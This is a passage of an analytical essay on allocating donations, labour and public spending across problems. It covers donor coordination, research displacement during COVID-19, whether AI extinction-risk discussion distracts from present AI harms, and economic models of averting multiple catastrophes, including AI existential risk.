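The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, replied that Landsburg wrongly treats the amount a person gives as fixed. Someone who gives to CARE and then sees an appeal for cancer research may give extra money without giving less to CARE. The extra money would still have done more good at the better charity, but the donor might not have given it there.

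EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* lists several reasons for splitting donations between charities. One is that new evidence may change a donor's mind, though that is a reason to switch charities later, not to split today's gift. Another is that supporting several charities may make it easier to learn about each. Splitting also reduces the risk that a donor's gifts achieve nothing, which can be demoralising. The article recommends James Snowden's philosophy chapter *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019) as further reading.

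But wanting to be sure of making a difference can lead donors to make worse choices. The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas illustrate this with a coin toss that represents a donor's uncertainty. The table shows how good the world ends up, with simple numbers filled in.

| Donor's choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Give to the first charity | 20 | 10 |
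| Give to the second charity | 11 | 21 |

The first charity always adds 10. The second adds 1 if the world's total would otherwise be 10, and 21 if it would otherwise be 0, and the two cases are equally likely. A donor who wants to be sure of making a substantial difference would pick the first, which leaves the world with an even chance of 20 or 10. The second would give it an even chance of 21 or 11, so the donor would be accepting a worse prospect for the world to be more certain of their own contribution. Uncertainty about which moral outlook is right may be a better reason to split donations.

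### Large donors and crowds of small ones

Landsburg's argument depends on the gift being small compared with what the recipient can use. A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars may exhaust the best opportunities in a field, and even an ordinary donor can fully fund a very small project. The median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work to reduce risks to humanity's future, was about $8,200 in late 2022.

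Many small donors can also overshoot together. Suppose effort stands at 5 units on A and 1 on B, and 100 donors each have 0.2 units to give. Each correctly works out that A is the better cause. If they all give to A at the same time, effort on A rises to 25 while effort on B stays at 1, and the marginal return on B is then two and a half times that on A.

The best totals would be about 23.6 for A and 2.4 for B. The donors could reach them by each giving 93 per cent to A and 7 per cent to B, or by giving through a shared fund. They could also take turns and check the totals before each gift, in which case each donor could again choose one cause. A small donor's best choice therefore depends on how many other people are reading the same advice.

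### When funders disagree

Deciding where to give is harder when donors disagree about how the total should be divided. Ariel Simnegar proposes in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* that donors should support whatever they think the largest funders neglect most. Simnegar imagines Alice and nine other managers each investing $1 million of a shared portfolio. Alice wants 70 per cent of the total in stocks and 30 per cent in bonds, but the others buy only stocks. She should put her whole million into bonds, even though she thinks most of the portfolio should be in stocks.

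A reader replied with a case of 100 managers. Half want only stocks, and half want an even split between stocks and bonds. If each invests their own money the way they want the total invested, the combined portfolio will be 75 per cent stocks and 25 per cent bonds. If the managers who want an even split counterbalance the others by buying only bonds, the total will be half stocks and half bonds. They then get exactly what they wanted, and the other group's opinion has no effect. The managers also have a reason to hide their plans or wait until everyone else has invested.

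Simnegar agrees that secrecy would be a bad norm, but replies that the same problem arises whenever donors try to account for one another's choices. The duty to share information described in *Health Research Funders and Justice* would help with the secrecy but not with the disagreement.

Counterbalancing is easier to defend when the larger funder left a gap by oversight or because of a constraint. When Open Philanthropy withdrew from several causes, including invertebrate and wild animal welfare, its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, said he supported other people funding them.

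Donors who counterbalance should also look at total spending worldwide, since one group of funders can neglect a cause that is crowded overall. Several readers made this point to Simnegar. One gave the example of protecting democracy, which receives little money from effective altruists but a lot from others.

### Choosing a job

A worker's choice also depends on what they are good at. When effort stands at 5 on A and 1 on B, an average worker does twice as much good on A as on B, but someone who would be three times as productive on B should work on B. 80,000 Hours allows that personal fit could make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. Skills take time to build, so most workers have a stronger reason than donors to concentrate on one problem.

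If someone else would have taken the job, a worker adds only the difference between what the two would achieve. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people attending a meeting of effective-altruist leaders how much money would compensate their organisation for losing its preferred applicant. For a typical junior post, the average answer was about $89,000 if the organisation could hire its second choice and $272,000 if the post stayed empty. For a senior post, the figures were $455,000 and $1.45 million. By these estimates, the second choice provides about two-thirds of the value of the first. Several respondents found the questions too difficult, so the figures are rough. They also leave out any good that the displaced applicant does in another job.

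A problem may have plenty of money but few workers. Suppose the effective effort on a problem is the square root of money times people. If the good done is proportional to effective effort, quadrupling the money doubles the value of the next worker. If returns to effective effort are logarithmic, the value of the next worker depends only on how many people already work on the problem, so someone choosing a career can ignore the budget.

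### How effective altruists divide their effort

Effective altruists have compared where their money goes with where they think it should go. Lucas Moore's *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that the movement's organisations directed about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. The table compares how this money was divided with the 2024 opinions of the leaders in Rethink Priorities' survey and of the movement's members in a larger survey.

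| Cause | Money in 2025 | Leaders' ideal | Members' ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, mainly global health | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| Catastrophic risks and the long-term future | 30% | 45% | 35% |
| Animals | 10% | 24% | 24% |

(Another 5 per cent of the money went to climate change, and the rest was hard to classify.)

Animals received less than half the share that either group wanted. Members had given almost the same answer in an earlier survey, *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, where the average shares for farmed and wild animals added up to 24 per cent. The leaders' answers varied widely, from about 10 to 40 per cent for animals and from about 25 to 80 per cent for the long-term future.

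The people who answered the surveys mostly don't control the money. Moore reports that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80 per cent of it, and GiveWell's $490 million all went to global health. Many of GiveWell's donors may have no interest in the other causes. If GiveWell is excluded, Moore's estimates imply that about 35 to 40 per cent of the money went to global health, 40 per cent to catastrophic risks and 10 per cent to animals. The first two shares are close to the members' ideal, but the share for animals is still well below it.

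The result also depends on which funders count as part of the movement. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suggested that such tallies may leave out the grantmakers who give most of the money for the kinds of charities effective altruists favour.

The ideal shares for 2024 may also not have been right for 2025. Governments cut foreign aid that year, which probably raised the marginal return on some global health work. Over the same period, the movement's spending on catastrophic risks rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million, which probably lowered the marginal return there.

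The leaders were asked about resources, which include labour as well as money. When members described their own work in 2024, 27 per cent of their answers were AI risk, 12 per cent global health and 12 per cent animal welfare. Global health therefore received half the money but a much smaller share of the movement's labour. This division may be sensible, because health charities can hire from a large workforce outside the movement, while fewer outsiders work on the AI risks that effective altruists worry about most.

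## Does work on one problem take effort from another?

When a health charity hires a nurse, she may come from a hospital, from another charity or out of retirement. Her new patients get the same care in each case, but other people's loss varies a great deal. The splits of 11 units between A and B assumed that every unit used on one problem leaves one less for the other. In practice this is only sometimes true, and people who disagree about whether to compare problems at all often make opposite assumptions about it.

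The diversion argument treats any work on a lesser problem as a loss to a worse one:

1. The total amount of effort is fixed.
2. Effort that goes to a lesser problem could therefore have gone to a worse one.
3. The same effort would do more good on the worse problem.
4. So nobody should work on the lesser problem until the worse one is solved.

The capacity argument treats the comparison as beside the point:

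1. A society has millions of people with different skills and interests.
2. It can therefore work on many problems at once.
3. People need to compare problems only if work on one prevents work on another.
4. So they don't need to compare them.

The diversion argument assumes that the total supply of money and people is fixed and that both can move freely between problems. It also wrongly equates severity with marginal return. Even with a fixed total, some resources should usually go to the lesser problem once returns on the worse one have fallen far enough.

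The capacity argument starts from a true premise, that a society can work on many problems at once. But a society could do that even if its total effort were fixed, by giving each problem less. Work on problem B can slow work on problem A without preventing it. The argument's conclusion follows only if the effort spent on B could never have gone to anything better.

How much a worse problem actually loses is an empirical question. Suppose the next unit of effort would do 2 units of good on A and 1 on B, and a campaign brings one more unit to B. If a share d of that unit comes from A and the rest is new, then:

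net good = (marginal return on B) − d × (marginal return on A) = 1 − 2d

The campaign does harm overall if more than half of its effort comes from A, and good if less than half does. If all of the effort is new, the campaign does 1 unit of good. But if the campaigners could have raised the same new effort for A, they could have done 2 units, so they still have a reason to compare the problems even though their campaign takes nothing from A.

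### Fixed budgets and growing ones

With a fixed budget, spending more on one problem means spending equally less on others. An agency with £100 million for grants can't spend another £1 million on asthma without cutting £1 million elsewhere. A sensible agency would drop its weakest grant, which need not be for the worst disease.

Flory and Kitcher's proposal to enlarge the whole research budget would avoid such cuts, but the money would have to come from taxpayers or other public services. Similarly, a country that guards against several catastrophes has to pay for all the precautions out of one national income.

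Charitable budgets can grow when people notice a new problem. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) followed more than 100,000 British donors through six national appeals for disasters and humanitarian crises, using daily records of gifts to 80,000 charities. Gifts to the relief charities jumped after each appeal. Gifts to all other charities also rose for about five weeks, then fell below their usual level for the next five. Over 20 weeks, the other charities received about as much as they would have without the appeal, so total giving rose. Just over half of these donors were in the top tenth of givers in the country, so people who give less may behave differently.

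In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) found something similar using American tax records and 327 deadly tornadoes. For each death, households in the same state but at least 20 miles from the tornado's path together gave about $2 million more to charity. Charities in those areas didn't appear to lose anything.

Both results are evidence against a fixed pool of donations, but they don't show that the extra giving took nothing from other uses. Donors would otherwise have spent or saved the money, and some of it may have gone to causes that charity records leave out. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent while political donations, which wouldn't appear in charity records, fell by 18.8 per cent.

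Many laboratory experiments also find that an opportunity to give to one charity reduces gifts to others. Deryugina and Marx cite a 2019 review by Gee and Meer, who called the evidence "decidedly mixed". They also note that Americans have donated a fairly constant share of their income over time. A disaster may raise giving for a few months while barely changing the long-run total. If so, a charity that makes one emergency appeal takes little from others, but a new cause that people keep giving to may take more.

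### People who can't easily change fields

Labour is harder to move than money. Flory and Kitcher thought that individual scientists had a responsibility to help correct the neglect of poor people's diseases. Wang notes their example of researchers switching from arthritis to infectious disease. Whether such a switch would help depends on how good arthritis researchers are at studying infections.

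*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work. According to Nature Asia, it covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. The further researchers moved, the less influential their new work was. Papers by people who had moved a long way were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be among the most cited 5 per cent. This held across fields and career stages.

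Citations don't measure how much good research does, and a less-cited paper on malaria may help more people than a well-cited one on arthritis. But the penalty is a reason to expect a scientist who changes fields to add less to the new field than the old one loses. If she would be half as productive in the new field, the move is worthwhile only if a unit of skilled work there does more than twice as much good as in the old one.

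When labour is stuck in this way, the diversion argument is weak for individual scientists but still has some force for the people who fund them. A funder can let an arthritis grant end and give the money to someone who already studies malaria. Once every good malaria researcher has enough money, a funder who wants more malaria research has to train new researchers.

Changing fields seems to carry a smaller penalty at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines people applying for PhDs in fields other than the one they had studied. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average change of field was associated with a fall in the chance of admission from 15 per cent to about 14.2 per cent. Those who enrolled were also about 11 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time. These penalties are not prohibitive. The supply of specialists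 may be fixed this year, but a funder's grants will influence what students choose to study, and so who is available in ten years.

### Why "there are worse problems" is a bad reason to do nothing

Suppose residents ask their council for a pedestrian crossing on a dangerous road, and someone objects that malaria is a much worse problem. The council can't spend its road budget on malaria, so refusing to build the crossing wouldn't save anyone from the disease. The severity of malaria would be a reason not to build the crossing only if the effort would otherwise go to fighting malaria.

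Even if the council could send the money abroad, the objection compares the severity of the problems when it should compare how much good the next pound would do. A cheap crossing that prevents several deaths might do more good per pound than further spending on malaria, however many people malaria kills. The objection also applies to almost every problem, since there is nearly always a worse one, so if everyone accepted it, only one problem in the world would get any attention.

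Someone who hasn't yet decided how to spend £100 is in a different position. They can send it almost anywhere, so it makes sense to ask whether it would do more good on another problem. Replying that society can work on both problems doesn't answer this question, because the person can spend each pound only once.

*Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* discusses how both points can be true. A critic feared that medical research would lose its funding if everyone gave only to the most effective causes. Ozy replied that a society full of such donors would still support a variety of charities. Scott, like Landsburg, thought a small donor should give to one charity, but he added that the best one keeps changing as money arrives. Once the people who most need bednets have them, research on a neglected disease may be a better use of the next gift. Donors who each choose one cause can therefore support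 many causes between them.

### When is it efficient to work in parallel?

Parallel work is most useful when people can't do one another's jobs. Suppose diseases A and B each need a year of laboratory work followed by a year of clinical trials, with different people doing each job. If a funder finishes A before starting B, the laboratory is idle in the second year and the trial staff are idle in the third, and the treatment for B is ready after four years. If the laboratory starts on B as soon as it finishes its work on A, the treatment for B is ready after three years, and the treatment for A isn't delayed.

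If everyone can work on either disease, and doubling the staff halves the time the work takes, it is better to finish one treatment before starting the other, as with problems P, Q and R. Dividing the staff would delay the treatment for A by a year without making the treatment for B arrive any sooner.

Often, though, twice as many people can't do the work in half the time. Doctors who want to know whether a treatment prevents relapses within a year have to wait a year, however many staff they have. While they wait, the spare staff can work on another disease with almost no delay to the work on the first. But if the work on the second disease depends on results from the first, such as an imaging method that the first team is still developing, people who start on it now may have to redo their work.

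Start-up costs are another reason to concentrate. If each disease needs its own £4 million laboratory, a funder with £10 million can spend £6 million on research into one disease or £1 million on research into each of two. If the two diseases can share a laboratory, the funder can spend £3 million on each.

Knowledge can also carry over from one problem to another, as it did when HIV research led to treatments for hepatitis C. The formula's d can then be negative, because work on one problem adds to progress on the other. All these considerations apply even when the funder knows how hard each problem is. Uncertainty about difficulty is a separate reason to work on problems in parallel, and Cotton-Barratt's conjecture is based on it.

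### What research on COVID-19 displaced

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large, sudden test of how much work on one problem takes from work on others. Governments and other funders added new money as well as moving existing money. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics* (Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that funders made $7 billion available for research on the virus in the first nine months of 2020. But nobody could train thousands of new scientists in that time, so people who had been studying something else had to do much of the work. Some critics called this shift "covidization" and feared a loss of expertise on other diseases.

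*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) compared 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020, sorted into about 28,000 topics. Output on the topics most closely related to COVID-19 rose more than sixfold. On unrelated topics, the number of papers fell by 10 to 12 per cent and the number reporting clinical trials fell by 24 per cent. Scientists also seem to have used old grants for the new work. On the most closely related topics, the number of papers that listed a grant from before 2019 roughly tripled, although hardly any of those grants can have been meant for pandemic research.

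These figures probably overstate how much COVID-19 research took from other research. The fall in research on unrelated topics is the difference between 2019 and 2020, so it includes the effects of other changes, such as closed laboratories. Sponsors had suspended about 1,200 clinical trials by July 2020, and many of those would have stopped even if no scientist had changed topic. *Collateral damage*, a 2023 study, found that publication rates fell by similar amounts in medical and non-medical fields. If the main cause had been scientists switching to COVID-19, the fall should have been larger in medicine, where researchers could switch most easily.

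Journals also affected the figures by publishing papers on the virus faster than other papers. Raynaud and colleagues estimated that nine leading medical journals published 18 per cent fewer studies on other subjects between February and December 2020 than expected from their earlier output. The size of the drop depended largely on whether editors treated their space as fixed. *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ* and three other journals cut their output on other subjects from a combined median of 19 studies a week to 15. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and two others added papers on COVID-19 and published about as many on other subjects as before. Another journal, *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, more than doubled its output on other subjects. A study that *The Lancet* rejected may also have been published elsewhere.

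Across all of science the effect was much smaller. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 17 million papers and found that COVID-19 was the subject of 3.7 per cent of English-language output from 2020 to 2022. The number of journal articles on other subjects rose from 3.64 million in 2019 to 3.90 million in 2020 and 4.10 million in 2022. Growth did slow, with monthly output rising by 7,260 articles each month in 2019 but by only 1,385 each month afterwards. However, the 2019 rate would have increased monthly output by nearly 30 per cent in a year, so it was unlikely to last. The paper found no such slowdown in preprints, which scientists post online before a journal has accepted them, except in biology and medicine.

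The evidence suggests that COVID-19 took some effort from other medical research, especially clinical trials, and little from the rest of science. The shift may still have been right, because scientists developed vaccines in record time, and for a while the marginal return on that work was probably far higher than on most of what they put aside. Riccaboni and Verginer say there is no conclusive evidence on whether too many scientists switched.

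### Does worry about one threat reduce worry about others?

People's concern might be limited even where money is not, an idea psychologists call the "finite pool of worry". Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* by surveying the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. The respondents' concern about climate change had hardly fallen, and they rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19.

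Other researchers have found the opposite. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites studies in which worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it all fell during the pandemic. It also cites evidence that such worry falls during wars, but calls the overall evidence mixed. The findings may differ partly because worry and attention behave differently. People can go on believing that climate change is dangerous while they read about something else, but space on a newspaper's front page is limited.

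Concern about a problem may affect how much is spent on it. *Credible Threat* reports that people who saw the coronavirus or climate change as a greater threat were more likely to support government spending on research to reduce that threat. But respondents didn't have to say what the government should cut to pay for the research.

### AI extinction risk and present harms

Since 2023, people concerned about AI have argued over whether talk of human extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, suspect that people who invest heavily in AI companies use talk of extinction to divert attention from what the companies' products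 do now.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out a formal version of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future systems. The second is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

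Swoboda and colleagues find most of the argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Politicians have also kept working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues add that regulating present harms may also reduce the risk of extinction, so companies that stress future dangers might well bring more regulation on themselves.

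They do concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might want developers to put their effort into cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Their evidence also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Newsom's bills show that legislators didn't ignore present harms, but they might have passed more bills, or stronger ones, if nobody had been discussing extinction. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.)

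An experiment can deal with that problem by comparing people who have read about extinction with similar people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

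| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The increases in the last three rows are also weak evidence, because only the first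 experiment's increase of 0.18 was significant after the same correction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on these results, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes made a narrower claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Her wording fits the evidence better. Participants read a few headlines once, rather than following the news for years. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a legislator with one free day in the parliamentary timetable, or a foundation with one grant left, has to choose between risks.

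*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues report that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding as interest in extinction risk grew. Some displacement may still have occurred, because their funding might otherwise have grown faster. To measure displacement, researchers would need records of grants and staff, and a comparison group unaffected by talk of extinction.

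Some work may serve both causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. It proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If the argument is right, some of the effort on present harms also reduces existential risk.

Displacement is also likely to depend on the kind of effort. A lawyer who specialises in discrimination probably wouldn't work on extinction risk even if nobody hired her to fight biased algorithms. But a regulator with twenty engineers who can test either whether an AI system is biased or whether it helps people make weapons has to decide how to divide their time.

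## Does the rule hold when some problems could be catastrophic?

Funding asthma research barely changes the value of funding malaria research, because a medical research budget is a very small part of a country's income. But preventing a nuclear attack or a devastating pandemic can cost and save so much that it changes the value of every other project. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society may then do best not to avert some catastrophes, even though each would be worth averting if it were the only threat.

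### Two catastrophes, one worth averting

In the simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society pays to avert them. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, now and later. When it faces both, society would sacrifice up to 40 per cent of consumption to avert one. After that, it would sacrifice only 33 per cent of what remains to avert the other. The cost lies between these two figures, so society should avert one catastrophe but not the other.

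The first project makes the second less worthwhile for two reasons. People have already paid for one project, so a further sacrifice hurts more. They also expect a richer future, and losing half of a good income does less harm than losing half of an income that another catastrophe has already halved.

Both effects depend on how much more an extra pound matters to poorer people. Martin and Pindyck call this risk aversion and write it as η, but η already stands for curvature here, so γ will stand for risk aversion. An extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ is 2, as in the example. When γ is exactly 1, losing a given percentage of consumption does the same harm at any income, so neither effect arises and society can judge each catastrophe on its own.

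### Choosing from a longer list

For each catastrophe, let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up permanently to avert it while the others still threaten. Let τ be the share they would actually have to give up. Martin and Pindyck convert both into changes in welfare:

benefit B = (1 − w)^(1 − γ) − 1

cost K = (1 − τ)^(1 − γ) − 1

Society should then avert whichever set of catastrophes has the highest score:

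score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add up, but the costs multiply, so each additional catastrophe must offer a larger benefit relative to its cost to be worth averting. If society averts catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if the benefit, B₂, is more than (1 + B₁) times the cost, K₂.

Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list can give the wrong answer. Suppose the first of three catastrophes has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and the other two each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 1.33, which is higher than averting only one of the others. Averting all three scores 1.37. But averting only the second and third scores 1.41, the highest of any combination.

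Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real threats, using rough figures that they describe as speculative.

| Catastrophe | Average years between events | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting (τ) | Most people would pay (w), γ = 2 | Avert if γ = 2? | Avert if γ = 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 50 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Climate | 250 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | Yes |
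| Nuclear terrorism | 25 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 25 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | No |
| Floods | 6 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 7 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 33 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | No |

All seven pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because people would pay more to avert each one than averting it costs. But the best policy averts only five of them when γ is 2 and four when γ is 4.

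A government that ignored this advice, judged each threat separately and averted all seven would do only slightly worse than the best policy. By the same formula, people would be about 1 per cent worse off at a γ of 2 and about 2 per cent worse off at a γ of 4. Averting none would leave them 22 and 34 per cent worse off, respectively.

### What happens to proportional shares?

Governments can usually reduce the chance of a catastrophe more easily than they can rule it out. When Martin and Pindyck allow for this, and returns diminish on every threat, the best policy satisfies a familiar condition:

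B × (reduction in the chance of the catastrophe from the next unit of spending) = 1 + (total benefit from all the projects)

The right-hand side is the same for every threat, so this is the equal-marginal-returns rule with B as the measure of severity. A new project raises the threshold for all the others equally, so the interaction between projects affects how much society should spend in total but doesn't by itself favour one threat over another. If each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of every risk, the best shares of effort are still proportional to severity.

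But severity must now be measured by B rather than by the average loss. One large loss reduces welfare more than many small losses with the same total, because it leaves people much poorer. In the table, bioterrorism costs an average of 0.12 per cent of consumption a year and climate catastrophe 0.08 per cent, so making effort proportional to average loss would give bioterrorism one and a half times as much. Measured by B, the two are about equally severe at a γ of 2, and climate catastrophe is almost three times as severe at a γ of 4.

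### Catastrophes that kill

Some catastrophes kill many people without making the survivors much poorer. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed 4 to 5 per cent of the population of Europe and the United States but had little effect on the survivors' consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, extend their model to such events. They price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying.

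In the lower-risk scenario, a pandemic strikes once every 50 years on average and kills about 4 per cent of the population. If γ is 3 and a life is worth seven times a person's lifetime consumption, people would permanently give up about 10 per cent of consumption to end this threat. About 40 per cent of that willingness arises because a separate threat, severe economic crises, makes future consumption more precious. People would give up about 23 per cent to end the crises alone and less than 31 per cent to end both threats, which is less than the sum of the two separate figures.

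The 2015 selection rule no longer works once the model includes deaths, because the dead and the survivors don't lose the same amount. A planner then has to calculate total welfare separately for each combination of policies. The severity of a pandemic also depends on which other threats remain, so a government that ended economic crises would have to recalculate the share of effort it gives every other problem.

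### Jones on extinction risk from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers in isolation the risk that advanced AI kills everyone. He starts from a comparison with COVID-19. Americans responded to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent by cutting back their economic activity, which reduced GDP by nearly 4 per cent. Many experts think that AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile, though he accepts that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount for COVID-19.

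His main argument uses the value of a life. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, which implies that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, this would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, provided the spending removed the whole risk.

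It probably wouldn't, so Jones models its effect as follows:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^g]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and g is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Spending the first full year of GDP removes a fraction ξ of the removable risk, and each further year removes the same fraction of what is left. The curve has the same shape as Koopman's curve for a naval search. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes after ten years. Jones doesn't count future generations in this case.

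| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending was at least 1 per cent of GDP a year in 65 per cent of them and zero in 33 per cent, and it averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. The result can change abruptly with ξ, which nobody has measured. By his formula, the best level falls from 7.2 per cent of GDP to zero if spending a year's GDP would remove 15 per cent of the removable risk instead of 20 per cent.

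However, these spending figures are too high if a life is worth $10 million. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers each person's risk of death only from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000. The error appears to come from mixed-up units in this March 2025 version. Jones enters the value of a life as 180 years of consumption, but his formula counts consumption in ten-year periods, so the figure should be 18. With that change, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and in most of the simulations.

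Large spending is still justified if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. With the units corrected, a 5 per cent risk would justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP a year, and a 10 per cent risk would justify 15.8 per cent. Some spending may be worthwhile even at a 1 per cent risk. The first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the second on Jones's curve, but it would do much more good if returns were closer to logarithmic.

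### Other threats and cheaper lives

If five threats each justified spending 15.8 per cent of GDP when considered alone, a country that funded them all separately would spend 79 per cent. Long before that, people would be too poor for further sacrifices to be worthwhile, as in Martin and Pindyck's model. Each extinction risk also makes it less valuable to avert the others. If a second threat had an even chance of killing everyone soon afterwards, surviving AI would be worth about half as much. Economic crises have the opposite effect, because they leave people alive but poorer. Jones thinks other extinction risks are too small to change his results much.

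If only people alive today count, the proportional rule gives plausible budgets even when a 1 per cent risk of extinction is compared with ordinary causes of death. Spread over ten years, that risk is about 8 million expected deaths a year worldwide, while dementia caused 2 million in 2016. If the two were equally tractable, the rule would give extinction risk about four times as much effort as dementia, or more if it counted lost years of life, since dementia mostly kills old people.

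A funder who counts everyone equally would also compare the cost of saving a life across problems. In Jones's baseline, even the first dollars spent save American lives at about $25 million each. But extinction would kill people everywhere, and counting them all lowers the cost to about $1 million per life. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that vitamin A supplements save a child's life for about $3,000, according to Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Such cheap opportunities are limited. Open Philanthropy estimated that preventing all deaths of young children would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year, far less than 1 per cent of US GDP, which is roughly $290 billion.

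Other estimates of how much spending would reduce extinction risk vary enormously. Tarsney cites one by Benjamin Todd, in which $100 billion would lower the risk by one percentage point. Counting only people alive today, that is about $1,250 per life saved, which is cheaper than vitamin A. He also cites Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who suggest that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would remove at least 1 per cent of the risk of extinction from biotechnology. They put that risk at between 0.00016 and 2 per cent over a century. The cost per life is at most $156,000 at the top of this range, but could be as much as $2 billion at the bottom. The proportional rule requires problems to be comparably solvable, and nobody can treat extinction risk and vitamin A deficiency as comparably solvable when the estimates vary this much.

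### Counting future generations

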